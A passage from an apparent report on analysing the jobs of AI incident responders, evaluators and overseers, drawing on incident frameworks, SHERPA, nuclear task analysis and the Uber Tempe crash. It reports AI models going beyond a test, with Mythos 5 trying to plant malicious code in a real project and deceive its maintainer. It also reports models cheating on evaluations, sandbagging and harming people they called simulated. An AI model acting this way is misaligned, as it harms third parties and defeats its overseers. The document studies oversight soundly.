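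*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, gives more specific guidance. It is mainly about security but also counts declining accuracy, bias and harmful outputs as AI incidents. It tells responders to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. They should keep the model's raw outputs in particular, because a model generally won't produce exactly the same output again, even from the same input.

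NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. In July 2026, for example, a model attacked a real software project during a test. Responders to control incidents also have to make sure that the monitoring works, and that containment is strong enough before anyone restarts the agent.

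### A draft task list

The table adapts this material to the shop's chatbot. An analyst would use it as a starting point and have responders correct and rate the tasks. "Carries over" means that security responders already do much the same work.

| Task | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the conversations behind an alert or complaint, to decide whether it needs action, and record the reason if it doesn't | Carries over |
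| 2. Save the conversations, instructions, settings and model version before changing anything, to preserve evidence | Carries over, with different evidence |
| 3. Call in legal, customer service or the model's supplier, when the incident needs knowledge or authority the responder lacks | Carries over |
| 4. Repeat the inputs that led to the fault and count how often it recurs, to estimate its rate | New |
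| 5. Determine whether an attack, misuse or a malfunction caused the fault, to choose the right response | Partly new |
| 6. Restrict the chatbot or restore an earlier version, to limit the harm during the investigation | Carries over, with different controls |
| 7. Compare the harm from leaving the model in use with the harm from stopping it, to decide whether to withdraw it | New |
| 8. Check other products that use the same model or instructions, to find the same fault elsewhere | New |
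| 9. Search past conversations for people the fault affected, to correct what the chatbot told them | Partly new |
| 10. Test the repaired chatbot repeatedly, to decide whether it can return to service | Partly new |
| 11. Hand the case to the next shift with a note on what is known and what remains open, to avoid lost or repeated work | Carries over |
| 12. Write a review of the incident with the other teams, to prevent a recurrence | Carries over |

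Task 4 requires some statistics. Suppose the chatbot makes a false promise in 2% of conversations about refunds. If the engineer tries 20 such conversations, she has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no false promise, and she could easily conclude that the customer was mistaken. She needs 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, assuming they are independent and resemble what customers write.

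The same calculation applies when she tests the repair. If 149 new conversations contain no false promise, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 2%, the rate before the repair. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 such conversations. She would have to automate the test, and somebody would have to decide beforehand what rate the shop can accept.

Security responders also take systems offline, but a malfunctioning model may still be doing most of its work well. Suppose the chatbot handles 300 refund conversations an hour at night and makes false promises in six of them, which cost the shop €40 each. Over the seven hours until staff arrive, leaving it on would cost €1,680, while switching it off would leave 2,100 customers without an answer. The engineer could reasonably leave it on and block the topic of refunds. If it were instead giving six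 customers an hour the wrong dose of a medicine, she should switch it off at once. The shop can work out rules for such cases in advance, when nobody is tired or in a hurry.

The engineer has to know what caused the fault before she can trace it to other products (task 8). She can test this by giving the same instructions to last month's version of the model, though she may not be able to if the supplier has withdrawn it. If the false promises stop, the supplier's update probably caused them, and other shops that use the model could have the same fault. If the promises continue, the cause may be the shop's own instructions, and she should check other products that share those instructions, such as the shop's telephone assistant.

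An analyst would use these tasks to infer requirements that the NICE role doesn't list. The responder needs to understand sampling and error rates, and know how a change of model or instructions affects the chatbot's behaviour. She must also be able to make a costly decision before she has all the facts. Detecting malware and analysing network traffic would matter only during an attack, so the shop's security team could provide those skills. The shop could then hire someone who knows the chatbot well, even if she wouldn't qualify as a security responder.

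The tasks also affect staffing. A week has 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. If each responder works five shifts, the shop needs at least five people to have someone on duty at all times, before allowing for holidays and illness. A plan with one engineer covers about a quarter of the week, unless she is also on call at night. Dartmouth College advises against twelve-hour shifts because of fatigue and suggests a fifteen-minute break about every two hours. Having someone on call costs less than a night shift and is probably sensible for a shop, but the plan then has to specify a backup in case she doesn't wake up.

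### What incident plans leave unassigned

Published plans are clearest about who leads the response. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example table of roles, which companies should adapt. In it, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking the model offline, and an engineer takes it offline after consulting the legal staff. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, for the state's agencies, tells any staff member who suspects an incident to report it to the AI system's owner, who leads the investigation. The City of San José sets up a response team before any incident occurs. It also counts near harms as incidents, meaning cases where only outside luck prevented damage, so a false promise of a refund would count even if the customer never claimed it.

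The coalition's table has only five activities: declaring the incident, investigating it, taking the model offline, communicating with outsiders, and writing the final report. It assigns no one to find the people the system harmed or to put the model back into service, although the framework has responders identify affected users and requires leadership approval at key stages of recovery. At the shop, tasks 9 and 10 could therefore have no one assigned to them.

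The framework also calls for companies to define decision thresholds but doesn't suggest a level of harm at which they should withdraw a model. That is understandable, since a shop and a hospital need different thresholds. But if the shop never sets one, the engineer has to choose between leaving the chatbot on and waking a commander who may not answer. A standing rule could let her switch it off and explain in the morning. Without that permission, she has much less causal power than she appears to have in the plan, even if the switch works.

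The largest gap is between companies. The Coalition for Secure AI makes suppliers responsible for the model's robustness and the businesses that use it responsible for detecting incidents. If the shop discovers a fault that the supplier's update caused, this division doesn't settle who must withdraw the update or warn the other shops. The shop doesn't know who the other shops are, and the supplier may not know about the fault until the shop reports it. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, asked at the May 2026 workshop who should act across this chain when an incident occurs. In November, NIST still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

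People outside the chain may have even less protection. The October guidance from the three US agencies includes coordinating with affected parties among its ten practices, but Parnes (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. If someone else's agent damages a company's systems, the company will need its own responders, who may have no access to the agent's logs.

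A duty to report incidents doesn't solve this. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, warns against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for the ability to respond. The shop could notify every authority on time while its chatbot kept promising refunds. An analyst who checks for tasks without an owner, as in the hiring case, should therefore ask the shop, the supplier and any other company involved who is responsible for each task, because each may well name another company for tasks 7, 8 and 9.

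## What does the job of an AI evaluator require?

An AI evaluator tries to find a model's faults before release, whereas the engineer at the shop deals with the chatbot's false promises after customers have read them. To learn whether a customer-service model reveals other customers' addresses, for example, the evaluator might write 500 requests for addresses, have software send them, judge what the answers mean, and tell the shop whether the model is ready.

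A task list for an AI evaluator's job can easily leave out the difficult parts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator has to check how a model passed a test as well as whether it did. AISI has also released a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a run, and another that stops a test once the estimates are precise enough.

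### Flanagan's critical incident technique

An analyst can find out what such a job demands by collecting examples of people doing it well or badly. The American psychologist John Flanagan described this method in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954). It grew out of his work for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. In 1941, his programme examined why flying schools had dropped 1,000 trainee pilots. Instructors had often given reasons such as "poor judgment" or "unsuitable temperament", which didn't help anyone design a test for applicants. In 1944, the psychologists instead asked combat veterans to describe an occasion when an officer's action had helped or harmed a mission, and to say exactly what the officer had done. They collected several thousand reports.

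Flanagan defined an incident as observable behaviour that is complete enough to support conclusions about the person. An incident is critical if the observer can tell what the person was trying to do and what effect the behaviour had. For example, "She noticed that 40 of the 500 requests had gone to last month's version of the model, and ran them again before reporting" describes an incident, but "She is careful with data" does not, because it doesn't describe observable behaviour.

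The analyst first gets people in the field to agree on the aim of the job, because an action can only help or harm in relation to an aim. Observers then describe what led up to each incident, what the person did, and why it mattered. The analyst groups similar descriptions from a small batch, names each group, and revises the names as more descriptions arrive. Each group becomes a requirement. For example, several descriptions like the one about the 40 requests would produce the requirement "checks which version of the model gave a result before reporting it".

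Flanagan considered a collection of incidents large enough when another 100 added only two or three new behaviours. For a simple job, 50 or 100 incidents might be enough, but a complex one could need several thousand. The critical decision method, which grew out of Flanagan's critical incident technique, instead examines a single case in depth.

The main weakness is that people report only what they remember. Flanagan describes a two-week study of foremen at a General Motors plant. Foremen who recorded incidents daily reported 315, those who recorded them weekly reported 155, and those who waited until the end reported 63. If the groups saw about the same number, the last group had forgotten 80% within two weeks. People are also more likely to remember dramatic events than typical ones. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking for daily notes, or for the most recent incident instead of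 the most striking one.

Neither remedy helps much with decisions that prevent trouble. If an evaluator refuses to connect a test machine to the internet, nothing happens afterwards, so nobody has an incident to describe.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test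 in nine of 43 runs. The tenth run involved a model from OpenAI.

Anthropic published its assessment in October, on the same day as AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In it, AISI asks why the model acted as it did, but also insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. People have to make sure that it does. Most public information about the people involved comes from AISI's August report and a statement by OpenAI (2026), *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

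| Question | What the organisations reported | What an analyst would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who set up network access? | AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so that they could download tools. This was standard in its cyber tests. | Who approved it for these models? Could an evaluator have refused? |
| Who prepared the task? | The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. They didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. | Who checked the instructions? Did anyone try to solve the task first? |
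| Who watched? | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers through general monitoring. AISI had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran. | Who was on duty, and had anyone read a transcript before the alert? |
| Who could stop the runs? | AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. | Could one evaluator have done this alone, at night, without asking? |
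| Who told outsiders? | AISI notified GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, before publishing, and worked with it to notify users. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published on 4 August. | Who decided the order and timing? When did AISI tell Anthropic and the maintainer? |

AISI stopped the runs impressively quickly, an hour after the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun up to three days earlier. The evaluation started on Saturday 25 July, and the alert came the following Tuesday morning. If AISI judged its evaluators only by how fast they respond to alerts, they would score very well, but the measure would miss the days when nobody noticed anything. A job analyst would therefore ask for the weekend rota before assessing the evaluators' skills.

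Reading transcripts at random is one way to notice sooner, but it can take a lot of reading. If 10 of 122 runs are bad, an evaluator who reads 10 complete transcripts has about a 41% chance of missing them all. She needs to read 30 to have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts from past tests for similar behaviour. At ten minutes each, one person working full time would need about four years to read them. Much of the evaluator's work is therefore deciding what an automatic scan should look for and checking what it finds.

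AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Flanagan's technique is poor at recording this kind of failure because nobody visibly did something wrong at a particular moment. If a task statement ties the review to an event, such as the arrival of a new model, a missed review can be identified when that event occurs.

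In a separate set of tests that summer, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew until Anthropic added more monitoring. OpenAI describes a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests models for it, where the invented name of a target happened to match a real website. In both cases, somebody had to test the isolation itself, because everyone believed there was no internet access and asking who had approved it would have found nothing wrong.

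An analyst could turn these events into six draft tasks for evaluators to correct and rate:

1. Review the agents' network access before the first run of each new model, to decide whether the test still justifies it.
2. Solve the task by the intended route, using the agents' own instructions, to confirm that it can be done.
3. Try to reach an outside website from the test machine, to confirm that the limits on access work.
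4. Monitor the runs as they happen, to detect actions outside the test.
5. Stop any run that goes beyond the permitted network, to limit the harm.
6. Tell the owners of affected systems and the model's developer what happened, to let them protect themselves.

The first task requires current knowledge of what new models can do, which an evaluator can learn. The fifth depends mostly on authority, which the law also requires employers to give other overseers. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure that operators can stop a test. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests, which seems right, since an evaluator can't give herself this authority. The sixth task overlaps with an incident responder's duties, so the evaluator and the responder would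 have to agree on who decides.

AISI has changed several of these conditions. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its evaluation work. An analyst would want to observe the new arrangement, partly to see who responds when the monitoring raises an alarm.

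One event is a tiny sample by Flanagan's standards, however thoroughly people investigate it, and this is the kind of event that everyone remembers. AISI said in August that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The decisions to use those controls may have prevented incidents that nobody will ever report. To learn from those decisions, an analyst would have to ask evaluators about ordinary weeks, for example when they last limited a model's access and why.

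### Judging what a result means

After the incident, AISI's researchers had to decide what the model's behaviour showed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access and gave models increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person. They recorded what each model did and, separately, how it answered when asked about the harm. Six of the seven models frequently continued with actions that, when asked, they said would harm real people.

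That finding depended on several judgments by the researchers. They left out another model, GPT-6 Astra, from this part because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the result. The wording of the question also mattered. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, so an evaluator who had tried only one wording could have reported a quite different result.

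Evaluators can't easily tell how seriously to take bad behaviour from a model that has reasoned it is in a simulation, because the model might behave better when the consequences are real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence. The July test supports this recommendation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and acted against them, so an evaluator who dismissed all such behaviour would have dismissed actions against real people. But AISI cautions that it saw few events, under unusual conditions and with some safety filters switched off, so an evaluator shouldn't report the behaviour as typical of ordinary use.

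These judgments are hard to turn into a performance standard. For example, the researchers listed 15 kinds of reasoning that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often models used them. An employer might want a new evaluator to classify 95% of such cases correctly. Before setting that figure, the employer would need to know how often experienced evaluators, working separately, classify the same case the same way.

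### How far experts agree

*TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, gives an idea of how much agreement to expect on judgments about AI safety research. It tests whether people and AI models can pick which of two safety proposals experts preferred, using 92 pairs. The best AI model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and about 50% for random guessing.

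Experts can judge well and still have a match rate of only 77%. Suppose two evaluators each choose the better proposal 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²). If one of them writes the labels, a third evaluator who is right about every pair will match only 87% of them, and would fail a standard of 90%.

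High agreement wouldn't show that the judgments are correct either because, as with Lawshe's ratio, experts can agree on something false. Hiring people who think alike would raise the match rate without improving anyone's judgment.

The test was also small. Guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time, so the best model's score was at the edge of what luck could explain. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though a score slightly below 50% would not show that a model prefers bad proposals. The rerun gives no sign that newer models judge safety research better, even though they have improved greatly at other tasks. For now, an employer that used one of them to grade its evaluators would mostly be adding noise.

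Evaluators have few shared rules for settling such disagreements. The international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

An employer can set a stricter standard for tasks where someone knows the answer. In an "auditing game", one team hides a fault and another tries to find it, so the result doesn't depend on opinion. AISI has used one to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. An employer could give the evaluator of the customer-service model ten versions, three of which reveal addresses under some condition, and count how many she identifies. She would still need judgment to decide whether a leak in one conversation out of 5,000 should delay the release. It would be fairer to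 assess that judgment by whether she considered the relevant evidence and explained her reasons than by how often she agrees with her manager.

### Independence and permission to speak

An evaluator can do all of this well and still have no effect if nobody outside her team hears the result. Her employer may have spent a great deal on the model and want to release it next week. The job description should therefore list independence and permission to speak alongside the tasks, not among the KSAOs. A brave evaluator may be more likely to report an unwelcome result, but an employer shouldn't design the job to require courage.

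A dispute at OpenAI shows why the job's requirements matter. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI says an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both the company's account and the researchers' in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

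The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

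A job analyst could not tell from these accounts who is right. She would ask for the written description of the work with METR, if one existed. It should state what information researchers could share, through which channel and with whose approval, and what they could do if a manager refused. A rule against sharing certain documents would support OpenAI's account if the researchers had shared them, while a duty to answer METR's questions would support Korbak's, at least for the answers it covered. If neither was in writing, a researcher could believe she was doing her job while her manager believed she was breaking the rules.

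Anthropic's agreement with METR on the misconfigured tests comes closer to such a description. Anthropic says that METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. An employee who answers METR's questions can therefore cite the agreement. But the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it, so an evaluator who finds something in the ninth week may need new permission.

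Outside evaluators also depend on the companies they test. In 2024, AISI described independent evaluation as critical to the safe development of AI, yet it can switch off a developer's safety filters only because it is a trusted testing partner. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets conditions for stopping a test. It is reasonable for a developer to review these things, but one that controls the scope could also exclude awkward questions. An analyst should ask who can remove a test from the plan and whether the evaluator may report its removal.

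The same applies to evidence. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts of the July incident, while a larger group could see versions with the sensitive information redacted. AISI also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Someone with only the redacted version might be free to publish a disagreement but unable to check the passage in dispute.

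Even an evaluator who is allowed to disclose an incident may not be required to. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, discuss another incident that July, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had been responsible while undergoing an internal evaluation. Arnold and Llerena argue for stronger requirements to share such information. Where the law doesn't require disclosure, the job description can still specify whom the evaluator must tell and by when.

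An analyst can use the critical incident technique to test whether these permissions work, by asking each evaluator about the last unwelcome result she reported, who tried to change it, and what happened to her afterwards. If an evaluator keeps quiet, her colleagues have no event to describe, so the analyst also has to ask each evaluator, in confidence, about results she considered reporting but didn't.

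## At which steps is an overseer likely to fail?

The critical incident technique relies on people who saw an error and remember it. An analyst can also go through a task step by step and ask what a person could get wrong at each step, even if nobody has got the task wrong yet. This second method suits oversight because some of an overseer's most important tasks, such as stopping an AI agent, may come up once a year or never.

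### Splitting a goal into steps

Hierarchical task analysis, which John Annett and colleagues described in 1971, starts with a goal. The analyst splits it into sub-goals and splits those again, until each step is small enough to examine separately. At each level, a plan sets out the order of the steps and the conditions for starting them.

Suppose a company has an AI agent remove duplicate entries from its customer database. One employee oversees this agent and four others. The agent has begun deleting the records of different customers who share a surname and a street. Her goal is to stop it with as little damage as possible. An analyst might split that goal into three sub-goals, each with two or three steps: detect the fault, stop the agent, and limit the damage.

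The plan could be: "Compare the agent's actions with its instructions while it runs. If they don't match, decide whether to stop the agent. If the damage may be permanent, stop it first, then look for the cause." A policy that tells the employee to stop the agent "if necessary" gives her the goal without the plan. She might then spend ten minutes finding out why the agent is deleting customers while it deletes more of them.

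### Predicting errors with SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, adds a list of possible errors to the steps. It was designed for the nuclear and petrochemical industries. Harris, Stanton and colleagues describe the method in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*. The analyst classifies each of the smallest steps as an action, a check, a selection, the retrieval of information, or communication. Each type has its own short list of errors, with 24 across the five types. For example, a person can omit a check, do only part of it, or check the wrong thing.

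The analyst keeps the errors that seem credible for that step. For each one, she records the consequence, any later step where the person could recover from it, and a remedy. She also rates the error's likelihood and seriousness as low, medium or high. The table gives one credible error for each of the employee's steps.

| Step | Error type | Consequence | Chance of recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
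| 1.1 Compare the agent's actions with its instructions | Check omitted | The agent goes on deleting customers | Low: no later step makes her look | Make the agent pause after 50 deletions until she has examined a sample |
| 1.2 Decide whether to stop it | Wrong selection: she lets it run while she investigates | More deletions | Medium: she may change her mind, but too late for some records | A written rule to stop first if the damage may be permanent |
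| 2.1 Select the faulty agent from the five | Right action on the wrong object | She stops a harmless agent | High, if she does step 2.3 | Put a stop button beside each agent's activity |
| 2.2 End its run | Action incomplete: she only closes the window | The agent continues in the background | High, if she does step 2.3 | Make closing the window end the run |
| 2.3 Check that the agent and everything it started have stopped | Check incomplete | A helper agent goes on deleting | Low | One control that cuts off database access for the agent and its helpers |
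| 3.1 Find the records it deleted | Incomplete information retrieved | Some customers stay deleted | Medium: they may complain | Have the database list every change automatically |
| 3.2 Tell the database's owner | Information not communicated | A colleague restarts the agent | Medium: the owner may notice | Block restarts until the owner approves |

Step 2.3 lets the employee recover from errors in the two steps before it, so the company should have her practise it, especially since she may feel she has finished once she presses the button. If she omits the check at step 1.1, no later step makes up for it, so the company would be unwise to rely on her alone for that check.

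### How well SHERPA predicts errors

Harris and colleagues tested the method on automatic landings in a modern airliner. Eight engineering graduates, none of them an expert in aviation or human factors, learned SHERPA and predicted the errors pilots would make. The researchers then surveyed 46 pilots who flew the aircraft. Together, the graduates predicted 52 of the 57 errors the pilots reported, and only four that no pilot reported.

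Individual analysts did much worse than the pooled predictions. On an index where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.68 on their first attempt and 0.71 four weeks later, compared with about 0.9 for the pool. A company using SHERPA should therefore have several people fill in the table separately and combine the results.

Even the pooled result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers wrote much of the pilots' questionnaire from the same task analysis they gave the graduates, so an error missing from that analysis could easily have been missing from both lists. The landing was also routine, unlike an emergency stop.

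SHERPA also seems better for identifying errors than for estimating how often they happen. A sample entry in the study lists setting the speed with the heading knob as a medium-probability error, meaning one that has happened once or twice. In the survey, 78% of the pilots said they had made this error.

### Task analysis for nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examines analyses of this kind when a company designs or modifies a nuclear plant. The company first decides which functions to give to people and which to machines. Its options range from manual control to full automation, with intermediate options such as operation by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, and operation by exception, in which it acts unless somebody objects.

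The NRC's criteria favour automation when the response must be very fast, very precise or often repeated. They favour people when the function needs knowledge and judgment, or when operators would otherwise get bored or lose track of what the plant is doing. The company must count monitoring the automation as part of the operators' work and consider all their duties together, because duties that are reasonable on their own may interfere with one another.

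The company then does a task analysis, working out what information, alarms and controls the operators need for each task, how long it takes, how many people it requires, and what they must know. The federal hiring rule described earlier drops rare tasks, but the NRC selects tasks largely by their importance to safety, so "stop the system" would stay on the list even if nobody had ever done it. The NRC's criteria include severe accidents, monitoring automated systems, and recognising when automation has failed.

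Training also has to be based on the tasks. NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* requires every company that operates a nuclear power plant to base its training on a "systems approach". The rule appeared in April 1993, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. NRC's *76.95 Training*, a similar rule for uranium enrichment plants, lists the steps in this approach. The company analyses the jobs, derives learning objectives from them, designs the training around those objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training according to how people perform at work.

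For the employee with five agents, step 2.3 could become the training objective "finds and stops every process that the agent has started". The company would test her on it and revise the course if she missed a helper agent in a real incident.

### Time available and time required

An overseer can do every step correctly and still finish too late. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide from 2007 on actions that workers take outside the control room during a fire, compares two times. The time available runs from the cue for an action to the moment when harm occurs without it. The time required is the time to diagnose the problem plus the time to carry out the action. A company should also allow a margin, so that

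diagnosis time + implementation time + margin ≤ time available.

Suppose the customer database permanently erases deleted records after ten minutes, and an alert appears four minutes after the agent's first wrong deletion. The employee then has six minutes to save that record. If she needs three minutes to understand what is happening and two to stop the agent and cancel the erasure, she finishes with a minute to spare.

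In the NRC's terms, this shows that the action is feasible, meaning somebody can do it in time. To call it reliable, the company would have to show that different people can do it repeatedly under varying conditions, with a high success rate. One success in three attempts shows only feasibility. If a colleague on the night shift needs seven minutes, the action isn't reliable. An alert two minutes earlier would give him eight minutes, which could help more than another training course.

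Sometimes no amount of training would be enough. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. Comparing the two times is a simple way to identify some of them before anyone takes the job.

It is hard to tell how much these practices have improved operators' performance. The NRC applied its training rule to every plant, which left no comparison group. The industry also changed much else after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, including control rooms and emergency procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published an overview of worldwide experience with the systems approach. It helps countries learn from one another, but such experience cannot isolate the effect of the training. Timed demonstrations are more convincing evidence, but they measure only whether particular crews can complete a particular action in time.

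### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to oversee it. The technology is long out of date, but few investigators have ever examined an overseer's work so closely. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber gave the operator four tasks:

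- monitor the road and the software
- take control in an emergency
- keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal
- notice unusual events and record them on a tablet

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber divided this work between two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside her and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. It told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test vehicles on the road. The remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road, and nobody sat next to her to notice if she did so for too long.

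Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, had no disciplinary record, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based that award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required measuring how much she watched the road.

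On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The table combines the software's data with the video of her face.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her previous movements at each change | Looking down |
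| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but doesn't predict a collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and suppresses braking for one second in case of a false alarm | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it struck the pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

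The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

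### What an analyst could have predicted

In SHERPA, the operator's error is classified as a check omitted at the step "watch the road". An analyst would have had good reason to rate this error as likely, because Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely looked for violations.

The recovery column would have been more worrying, because the only remaining safeguard was the software's alert. The second operator might have seen the pedestrian, but Uber had removed that job. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have stopped the car, but Uber had switched it off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and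 slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Comparing the time the operator had with the time she needed would have shown that the alert was useless. She had a few seconds to respond if her cue was the pedestrian, but only 0.2 seconds if it was the alert, which isn't enough for anyone to react and stop a car. Uber's design therefore worked only if the operator noticed the danger without help from the software. By the NRC's criteria, a response that has to be this fast is a strong candidate for automation.

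Task analysis would have helped less with other parts of the crash. It would not have revealed that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements each time it reclassified her. SHERPA would have predicted a missed check, but not that somebody would watch television for the whole trip, because its categories describe what goes wrong at a step and not why. A complete analysis of the operator's job might also have listed a hundred credible errors. The relevant one is easy to pick out after a crash, but Uber would have had to take it seriously beforehand.

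Many of the changes Uber made afterwards might have appeared in an analyst's remedy column. Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second suppression of braking and installed a camera system that, when the operator looks away for several seconds, alerts her and notifies a supervisor.

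### Loss of attention and excessive trust

The operator's behaviour was extreme, but the underlying problem is common. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it rarely fails, and evidence of such complacency from air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. Suppose an agent gets 999 of every 1,000 actions right and an overseer checks 100 a day. She will encounter one error every ten working days on average, and none in about 61% of five-day weeks (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Each uneventful check makes skipping the next one seem more reasonable.

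Bainbridge's best-known irony follows from this. As a system takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. Yet she still has to step in when the system fails, which tends to happen when the work is hardest. She loses skill over years but can lose track of the situation within minutes.

### Too many outputs to check

Overseers of AI agents often have the opposite problem, because an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. The overseer is often also a user with her own work to finish. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It describes "approval fatigue", in which people grant so many permissions that they stop reading what they approve.

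They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, a tired overseer's approvals could teach it to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to accept. They have not measured this risk, but an analyst could usefully ask the vendor whether it trains its agents on overseers' approvals.

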